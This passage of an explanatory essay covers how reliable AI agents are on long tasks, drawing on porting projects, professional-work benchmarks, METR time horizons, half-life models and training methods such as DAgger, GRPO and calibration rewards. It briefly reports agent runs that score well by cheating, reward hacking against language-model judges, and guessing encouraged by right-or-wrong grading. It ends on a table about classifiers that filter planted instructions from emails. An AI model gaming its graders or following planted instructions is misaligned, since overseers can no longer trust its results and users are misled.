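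Automatic grading narrows the choice of tasks further. Sun and colleagues would reject, for example, the task "Design an RPG game with monsters", because nobody could check the result objectively. They would accept a task to reproduce a particular existing game, since a program can play both versions with the same moves and compare what happens. The second task is much less open-ended, although it may involve just as much programming.

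### Large software projects

The most impressive successes are in software, and many of them reproduce something that already exists. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to port it. Porting means rebuilding a program for a new setting, often in another programming language. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

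The old program made this work unusually easy to check, because anyone unsure what the new version should do with an input can run the old one. Programmers had also written tests for the existing software, each with an input and the expected result. An agent can translate one part, run the tests, correct the code where they fail and run them again. Each cycle uses few resources and needs no human judgement, so the agent can repeat it thousands of times. The engineer can concentrate on the cases that the tests do not settle.

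Code that passes its tests may still be incorrect. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and they may miss a security hole or code that will be hard to change later. The project also had a supervisor, so it isn't evidence that an agent could have done the same alone.

Anthropic claims similar speed for its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports the company's claim that an early tester used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that could have taken a team several weeks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, which doesn't cover how much repair the code needed afterwards.

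A second example had no existing program to copy. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents that each handle part of the work), which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. According to Anthropic's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the result starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. The agents could check many of these features by running the system. It was also a prototype that nobody had to depend on, so it could have faults that would be unacceptable in a product.

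Research is harder to check in this way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with another model on one of the papers ended similarly. Two case studies cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that agents can complete the engineering and still fail at the research. Checking that an experiment's code runs is not enough, because it takes an expert to judge whether the experiment answers the question.

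### From more output to more finished work

If agents produce drafts faster than people can check them, most of the extra output may never reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in software, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

These numbers show why lines of code are a poor measure of an agent's value. Before a release, somebody usually has to review the changes, combine them with other people's work and decide whether users want them, and most of that work remains even when the coding is faster. The extra code wasn't necessarily bad, though. One release can contain more changes than before, and people may not need more software just because programmers can write it faster.

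The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes BankerToolBench, a test from early 2026 in which agents had to produce working financial models, slides and reports. Its 100 tasks each take a junior banker five hours on average. Bankers judged none of the results ready to send to a client. They thought 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate changes and 41% a major rework, and considered the other 27% unusable.

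More than half of the bankers would still have used the work as a starting point, though it is only useful to a banker who knows what to fix. The test's pass mark is lower than being ready for a client. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 16% of single runs and passing 13% of tasks three times out of three. The successes were concentrated in the same few tasks, as on ShellBench. A bank could hand over those tasks first, but it would need to pay experts to identify them.

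### What the successes had in common

Whether an agent saves time can depend on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an agent finishes 20% of assignments that would each take an expert five hours, and the expert needs an hour to check each result. For every five assignments, she spends five hours checking and gets one finished piece of work, which she could have done herself in the same time. If an automatic test could check each result in a minute, she would save almost five hours. This calculation assumes that unusable drafts are worth nothing, which is too pessimistic for work like the bankers'.

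The agent also has to be able to use the check while it works. Agents' Last Exam hides the expert's finished files from the agent and uses them only for grading. This is necessary for a fair test, but it prevents the agent from comparing its draft with the right answer and trying again. An agent porting a program, however, has the old program and its tests from the first day. I therefore expect that some agents that fail professional assignments would do much better if their employers could supply similar checks, although such checks may be very hard to write for a legal opinion or a company valuation.

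Complete context also helps, because the agent has less to find for itself. The source code of an old program contains most of what an agent needs to know to reproduce it. In the GDPx finance task, the agent has to work out which of 2,000 files matter. GDPval, from 2025, includes the necessary details in the request, and Under30CEO gives this as one reason to treat GDPval's results cautiously.

Missing knowledge of the profession can do as much harm as missing files. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness and found that in about three quarters of them, the agent misunderstood the task or chose an unsuitable approach. It often improvised a script instead of using the software a professional would use. This breakdown covers one model in one harness, and newer models may fail differently. But greater intelligence does not automatically fix the problem.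 Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

The successful projects also allowed companies to catch or undo mistakes. A company can keep using the old version of a program until the new one passes its tests, and return to it if a fault appears later, but it cannot take back a faulty valuation after a client has acted on it. In the BankerToolBench study, 55% of bankers put the risk of a bad outcome above 99% if the agent's work went out unchanged.

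Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 is much less likely than the company's recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, according to Business Today. Completion rates don't show whether this is true. In Agents' Last Exam, for instance, agents work on a virtual machine and are supposed to write only to an output folder, so an agent that fails an assignment loses points but doesn't harm a client.

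## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. The simplest model of this assumes that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p however the others went, and that it can never repair an error. The whole task then succeeds with probability

success = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 90% of them, it must get about 99.9% of its steps right.

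The same formula gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate, n = log(success) / log(p):

| Steps the agent gets right | Longest task at 50% success | At 90% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

Small gains in per-step success therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks. Raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks about ten times longer. But the table also shows that someone who needs 99% success on whole tasks is limited to tasks about 1/69 as long as the ones the agent completes half the time.

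Steps are hard to count consistently. One action of the expenses agent may open a file, while another fills in a row after considering three emails. Two harnesses may also divide the same job into quite different steps. Researchers therefore often measure a task's length by how long it takes a person.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, produced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, and METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

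METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six runs at each task. Reviewers look for runs that scored well by cheating, which would otherwise inflate the horizon. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success against the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, the curve is

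success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%. None of this measures how long the agent itself works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

According to METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled the 50% horizon, to 4 hours 49 minutes (rounded to 4 hours 50 minutes in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), but its 80% horizon on the same original set of tasks was only 27 minutes.

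Later values are much less certain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few very long tasks and that the human times for many of them are guessed rather than measured. The upper limit is especially uncertain because a test can only show where an agent's ability ends if it includes tasks the agent fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

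In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives the model's 50% horizon as 16 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads its 80% horizon as about four hours.

The tasks are mostly about software and are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. METR's testers knew less about each project than someone who works on it every day, so the human times are probably too long for an experienced employee. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR used few testers and drew them from a biased sample of its peers. A mistake in the human times would change every agent's horizon but would affect the agents' ranking less.

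METR has since extended the set. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Length may not be the only reason this task was hard, since it also required judgement that programs cannot easily score.

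### The half-life model

Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls with task length as the radioactivity of a decaying substance falls with time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for METR's data. It is p^n with minutes in place of steps:

success = 2^(−t/h)

The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. Its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is 0.015 times its 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would therefore succeed 80% of the time on 97-minute tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of just over four minutes. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks,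 and that failing any one of them can fail the whole task.

The measured 80% horizon is 0.18 times the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and 0.09 times for Claude Opus 4.5, both lower than the half-life model predicts. Agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on very long ones than the model predicts, so the actual curve of success against task length is flatter.

Differences among tasks probably explain much of the fall in success. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

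Such differences flatten the curve, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the half-life model holds exactly, but an agent's half-life is 20 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Overall, its success rate is 80% on tasks that take 21 minutes and 50% on tasks that take just under two hours, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.18. At ten hours the agent still succeeds 35% of the time, almost entirely on tasks with the 20-hour half-life. With a single half-life of two hours, its success rate at ten hours would be only 3%.

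Figures from inside OpenAI show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the half-life model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%. The kind of work made a larger difference than this doubling in length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

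Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the rate change during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the half-life model when k = 1. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6. They changed little as the AI models improved, so progress came mainly from a lower risk of failure at every point in a task.

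Risk can fall as a task goes on even if agents don't become more careful. In the made-up case, the risk on each kind of task stays constant, and the combined risk falls only because nearly all the successes on very long tasks come from the easier kind.

Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. 80% horizons of 25 or 27 minutes are hard to interpret because a slight change in an agent's ability could change them greatly.

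### Errors that agents repair, and errors that spread

The p^n model treats every error as final, but agents can fix many of their own errors, for instance when a failed test reveals a bug. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps go wrong, and it notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Then only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many errors would give the same success rate without the extra work of repairing them.

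Agents can complete longer tasks than before, and better recovery from mistakes seems to be one reason. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the improvement mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than finding the skill or knowledge for any single action.

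An agent can only repair an error that it notices, and an early mistake can make later ones look right. Suppose the expenses agent wrongly decides that the stay in Lyon was a private trip. It then marks the train ticket and restaurant bill from Lyon as private too, and each new entry seems to confirm the first. These extra errors make no difference in the p^n model, because the first one has already made the spreadsheet wrong. They do matter if the agent can repair its errors, because they remove the contradictions that might have revealed the original mistake. Policies trained by imitation learning can drift in a related way when small errors take them into situations that their examples did not cover.

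*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect with a deliberately simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and in every turn had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on.

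The researchers varied how many of the earlier answers in the model's text were wrong, to test whether success fell only because the text grew longer. Models made more new mistakes when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and making models larger did not solve the problem alone. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected. The experiment used models from 2025 and an artificial task, so the effect may be weaker in today's agents. The result still gives a reason to doubt that every step has the same chance of success, and to keep uncorrected errors out of the text that an agent goes on reading.

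Agents can also repair mistakes only when the task allows it. Witkin quotes METR's observation that very few of its tasks are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake rarely does lasting damage. An agent that breaks a program on a test machine can usually restore it, but an expenses agent cannot unsend an email to a hotel. Agents may therefore have shorter horizons on jobs with many irreversible actions, even if they make no more mistakes there. Having several copies of a model vote on each step can catch some errors before they do harm, but it helps less when all the copies misread the same receipt.

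### From 50% to 99%

Marcus objects that a chart based on 50% success does not address reliability, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR does not dispute that the data are missing. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. Even if it does, we cannot tell from the growth rate how long the 99% horizon is today.

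Estimates of that length depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. For the agent with the five-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about four minutes under the half-life model and 16 seconds with Hamilton's k of 0.6. Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet it predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

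None of these numbers is a sound basis for a decision. Hamilton estimates that k is about 0.37 for people. By the same formula, a professional who completes half of all five-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a fifth of a second or less, which is absurd. The fitted curves may be accurate enough for success rates near 50% and still be badly wrong near 99%.

The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time can be shorter in real work than in METR's tests. Naam calculates from company data that this length is only about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He takes the gap between these times and METR's as evidence that METR's chart misleads people about real work.

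Part of the gap may come from how long METR's human testers took. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster. At that speed, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would shrink from four hours to 24 minutes, which is not far from the OpenAI figure. The comparison is rough because the companies' agents ran on different models and did different work.

High reliability can also be hard to reach when no part of the job is long. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 31 charges on the company card are similar, since the agent can match most of them separately in a few minutes each. If it gets each charge right 99% of the time, it will get the whole month right only 73% of the time. To get the whole month right 99% of the time, it would have to get about 99.97% of charges right. A 50% horizon of many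 hours is very weak evidence that it can do this, so the finance department would have to test it on many ordinary receipts.

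## What do neural networks contribute, and how are they trained to act?

The neural network in an expenses agent recognises invoices, works out that "taxe de séjour" on a French bill is the city tax and chooses what to search for next. It is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets them. Developers usually train the network first to predict text, then to imitate recorded runs, and finally by having it practise in simulated workplaces.

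### Three stages of training

In the first stage, the network receives ordinary text and gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The loss measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next:

loss = −log(probability of the actual next token)

A network that gave the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6. Training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right tokens.

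Learning to predict text better can give a network other skills. For instance, a network can predict the total on an invoice more accurately if it can add up the lines above. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a study by the AI company DeepSeek, measured this effect in a small model with 1.3 billion weights. The model solved 2.9% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test after training on general text, and 19.1% after further training on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text.

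A network that can continue a text about expense claims may still be unable to process a claim. It may not have learned how to phrase a request to a tool, when to check its work or when to stop. The second stage, imitation learning, teaches these skills by applying the same loss to records of successful runs. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, left the tools' replies out of the loss so that the network learned to write search requests but not to make up the results.

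In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions in its higher-scoring runs more likely. This stage requires many tasks, a place where mistakes do no harm and a way to score the results, but no examples of the right actions.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-R²*, measured what the last two stages added to one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has four billion weights. They had a larger model turn web pages into 4,000 office tasks. Each came with genuine files from the web and a rubric, which is a written scoring guide, with about 15 criteria on average. Claude Opus 4.5 then did the tasks, taking 18 steps on average. The small model imitated these runs on 3,000 tasks and practised on the other 1,000 by reinforcement learning. Its scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, rose at each stage:

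| Stage of training | Office documents | Other work, such as audio and video | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 31.1% | 37.8% | 32.4% |
| After imitation | 45.9% | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 48.9% | 51.0% |

Imitation helped about three times as much with office documents, the focus of the examples, as with other work, while reinforcement learning helped both about equally. The small model still scored far below Claude Opus 4.5, the model it had imitated, which scored 72.6%. The training did not target OfficeQA, a test of questions about documents, but the small model's score on it rose from 2.2% to 14.8%. A language model graded the GDPval work, and different graders might give different scores.

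Imitation can also make an agent more consistent. *Claw-Anything* (2026) tests personal assistants in simulated digital lives containing months of emails, calendar entries and app records. A language model invents each life one event at a time, including distractions such as discarded drafts. The researchers collected 1,500 successful runs in these simulations and trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate them. Its pass@1 on 200 separate tasks rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, and its pass^3 from 2.0% to 15.5%, so pass^3 went from a fifth of pass@1 to nearly half. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, because the same software generated the training and test tasks, though for different imaginary people.

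### Why imitation drifts

Recorded runs of a good agent cover only the situations that agent gets into. If Claude Opus 4.5 always files the right invoice, its runs never show what to do after filing the wrong one. If a policy trained on these runs files the wrong invoice, it then has to work on a spreadsheet unlike any in its examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a policy makes a mistake on a share ε of steps in the situations that the expert's runs cover, and a task has T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier: the expected number of mistakes can be as high as

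T² × ε

The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the policy also gets every later step wrong. If ε is 0.1%, a policy that never recovers makes about 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 steps and about 19 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes. If the policy returned to a familiar situation immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

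Language-model agents rarely perform as badly as the worst case, because the text from the first stage covers far more situations than the recorded runs. But the formula shows why more examples of perfect work may not be enough.

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects examples where the policy actually goes wrong:

1. Train a policy on the expert's runs.
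2. Let the policy attempt the tasks itself.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached.
4. Add these answers to the examples, train again on all of them and repeat from step 2.

In the expenses job, an accountant would look at half-finished spreadsheets, including some with mistakes, and state what to do next in each. After enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes beyond the expert's own is at most about

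u × T × ε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could repair any mistake in a step or two, u is small and mistakes grow only in proportion to the task's length. If a mistake is irreversible, like submitting a false claim, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

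Ross and colleagues showed that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where an automatic planner supplied the expert's answers. The method costs more for professional work, where a person may need several minutes to understand each situation. A stronger model could supply the answers more cheaply, but the policy would also learn that model's errors.

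### How reinforcement learning uses success and failure

Reinforcement learning also trains the policy in situations that it reaches itself, and replaces the expert's answers with a score. Most methods for language models rest on the policy gradient, which changes the weights after each action as follows:

change in weights = step size × advantage × gradient of log(probability of the action)

The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights makes the action more likely. The advantage is how much better the run turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the run's actions more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely.

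To calculate an advantage, the developer needs an estimate of the expected score. PPO, an older method, usually trains a second network of similar size to supply it. DeepSeekMath introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the runs serve as the standard for one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

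Suppose the expenses agent attempts one month's spreadsheet eight times, and three runs succeed. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or +1.29. Each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or −0.77. The total push towards the successful runs equals the total push away from the failed ones, and the sizes change with the number of successes:

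| Successes in eight runs | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a strong effect on training, but the agent learns nothing from a task when its runs all succeed or all fail. An agent that has never seen the tools in use might fail every time, which is one reason to start with imitation.

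GRPO scores are useful only when compared with those of other runs at the same task, so developers often use far more runs per task than with other methods (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). DeepSeekMath used 64 answers to each question. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the policy and usually penalises the policy for moving too far from an earlier copy.

### Which step deserved the credit?

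When the only reward comes at the end of a run, GRPO gives every token in the run the same advantage. If one of the five failed runs filled in 30 of the 31 rows correctly and put the wrong amount in the last, the correct rows would receive the same −0.77 as the wrong one. A pointless search in a successful run would receive +1.29.

Comparing many runs can partly separate useful steps from the others. If the agent chose the hotel's invoice over the booking confirmation in all three successes and in one failure, that choice receives a total push of 3 × 1.29 − 0.77, or about +3.1. But a search phrase that made no difference can also receive a positive push by luck. If the agent happened to use it in two successes and one failure, it receives about +1.8.

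Longer tasks make this worse, because hundreds of choices share one score and more of them will coincide with success by chance. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes unstable credit assignment as a particular problem for long tasks with rare rewards. Developers can use more runs, which takes more computing, or score each step separately. In DeepSeekMath, scoring individual steps worked better on maths problems than giving a single score at the end. For an office task, though, someone would have to judge, before knowing the result, whether opening a particular email was a good idea.

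### More reliable, or able to do more?

An agent's average score can rise because it has learned to do new tasks or because it succeeds more often at tasks it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues tried to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They tested models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The training used verifiable rewards, which a program can compute, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution.

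The trained models solved more problems than the original models when both had only a few attempts, but fewer when both had many. In one experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) gradually fell. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, an original model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Training increased both the number of problems that a model nearly always solved and the number that it never solved.

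This can still be a good trade for work that requires consistency. Suppose an agent succeeds at one task 60% of the time and at another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Its average pass@1 rises from 31% to about 48%, and its pass^3 rises from 11% to 43%. Its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because it can no longer do the second task. An employer who needs the first task done every month is much better off, but the loss could matter in open-ended work if a rare case required the lost ability.

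One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k at large k counts lucky guesses as successes, because a model that tries hundreds of times can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model beat the base model it was trained from at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

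Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the solutions themselves. For example, the original model had solved 25 of the hardest solvable GSM8K problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained correct reasoning. These checks covered few problems, so the reply still casts some doubt on the mathematical results. It casts less doubt on the programming results, which followed the same pattern, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

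Zhai and colleagues asked the same question about agents that use a search tool. They trained one copy of a small model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. They then gave the original model and both copies 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions that required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The original model solved 77 questions at least once, the imitation-trained copy 73, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning 81. They concluded that reinforcement learning can expand what agents are able to do on tasks where one search depends on the result of another.

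The evidence for an expansion is weak. The trained copy solved five questions that the original never solved, and failed one that the original had solved. Six tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, with nine questions that only reinforcement learning solved and one that only imitation solved. But pass@1 on these questions was about the same before and after reinforcement learning, so a user who let the agent try only once would have noticed no improvement.

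Both experiments used fairly small models, and Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and more interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. The evidence that training makes models more reliable on tasks they can already sometimes do is stronger than the evidence that it gives them new abilities, but it comes mostly from problems with short, checkable answers.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

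Right-or-wrong grading makes an agent more likely to guess. Suppose the expenses agent cannot find a receipt for a taxi and has a 20% chance of guessing the right category. If a correct row earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 on average and a blank earns 0. Guessing is the better choice however small the chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential tests of language models and found that this kind of grading was common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several well-known examples, including the programming test SWE-bench. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour models that guess, and reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward teaches guessing directly.

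*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changed the reward so that honesty about uncertainty pays. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

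If the model has a 70% chance of being right, it scores 0.40 on average by claiming 100% confidence, 0.45 by claiming 50% and 0.49 by claiming 70%. For any true chance p, the model scores highest by stating p, which gives an average of p². Being right more often therefore still increases its average score. Knowing which answers are wrong also increases it. The same model would average 0.70 instead of 0.49 if it gave its right answers full confidence and its wrong ones none.

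*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to reward honest confidence, would not work here. With that penalty, a model that accurately reports a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero stated confidence would get 0. With the Brier term, the honest attempt averages 0.25, so it scores higher than the deliberately wrong answer.

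In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The new reward improved it substantially while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not seen in training. It also did better than a separate classifier that estimated confidence after the answer. However, the experiments used single questions, and a long run can go wrong in many more ways. Training also requires a correct answer y for every task, which is easy to supply for a sum but harder for a judgement such as whether a dinner with a client was a reasonable expense.

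### Work that no program can score

Programs can check many coding tasks by running tests and many maths problems by comparing answers, but they cannot check whether an email to a hotel was firm without being rude, or whether an agent was right to interrupt its user. Such work usually lacks a verifiable reward, so in 2026 researchers tried using rubrics and language-model judges instead.

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online shop for computer parts with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and company policies. Experts wrote customer-support tasks and rubrics for grading them. The team trained a large model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks with 16 runs each. A language model judged the replies, and the reward was the share of rubric criteria that a reply met.

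After one training pass through the tasks, GLM 4.6 fully completed 36.76% of 150 separate tasks, up from 25.37%, or about 17 more tasks. It also improved on tests in other simulations, including a reported gain of 7.4% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The researchers all work for Surge AI, which built the shop, but the gains on other organisations' tests suggest that the model learned more than the details of one imaginary company.

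Rubrics can reward habits that a simple test would miss. When GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product in this shop, the search tool returned its maximum of ten results, which went back only to 18 November, and the model treated the list as complete. If a criterion requires the full list, such a run scores lower than one that continues to the next page. Fetching the remaining results would also help an expenses agent whose mailbox search stops at twenty messages.

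*CompoWorld* (2026) tries to discourage half-finished work, such as updating a customer's record without sending the required notification, by giving a larger reward for criteria that few runs in the group have met. The agent still gets partial credit, but it gains most by finishing the parts it usually leaves out.

Judges make mistakes, and training passes these on to the policy. In the example with eight runs and three successes, suppose the judge wrongly marks one of the successes as a failure. That run's advantage changes from +1.29 to −0.58, so training discourages a correct way of doing the job. Human labels also contain errors. According to DeepSeekMath, about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of maths solutions that trained people marked step by step. An agent can also learn to get high scores from the judge without doing the job well, which is a form of reward hacking.

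Mehta and colleagues reduce the risk of error by making each criterion a specific factual claim, for example that the reply should identify a power supply as too weak for the graphics card. A judge can check this against the shop's records. But this means rubrics work best for the parts of professional work that are closest to having a right answer. An expert also has to list the criteria beforehand, and nobody can list them all for an open-ended task.

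Simulations avoid part of the problem because their designers know the answer. In *Claw-Anything*, the model that writes the grader receives the relevant facts without the distractions that the agent has to search through. Even there, agents succeeded at only 6.7% of tasks when they had to notice by themselves that something needed doing, compared with 25.9% of tasks that a user had requested. An employer could train an agent on months of real expenses, but would first have to decide which unrequested actions were helpful and which a nuisance, and two employees might well disagree.

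## What can learned classifiers catch, and what do they miss?

Even a well-trained policy makes mistakes, so developers often add learned classifiers that check an agent's inputs, actions and results. Such a classifier may be a small network trained for one purpose or a full language model with written instructions. In the expenses agent, classifiers could do four jobs:

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What follows |
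|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering inputs | An email or web page that the agent is about to read | The chance that it contains planted instructions | The harness removes the text or adds a warning |
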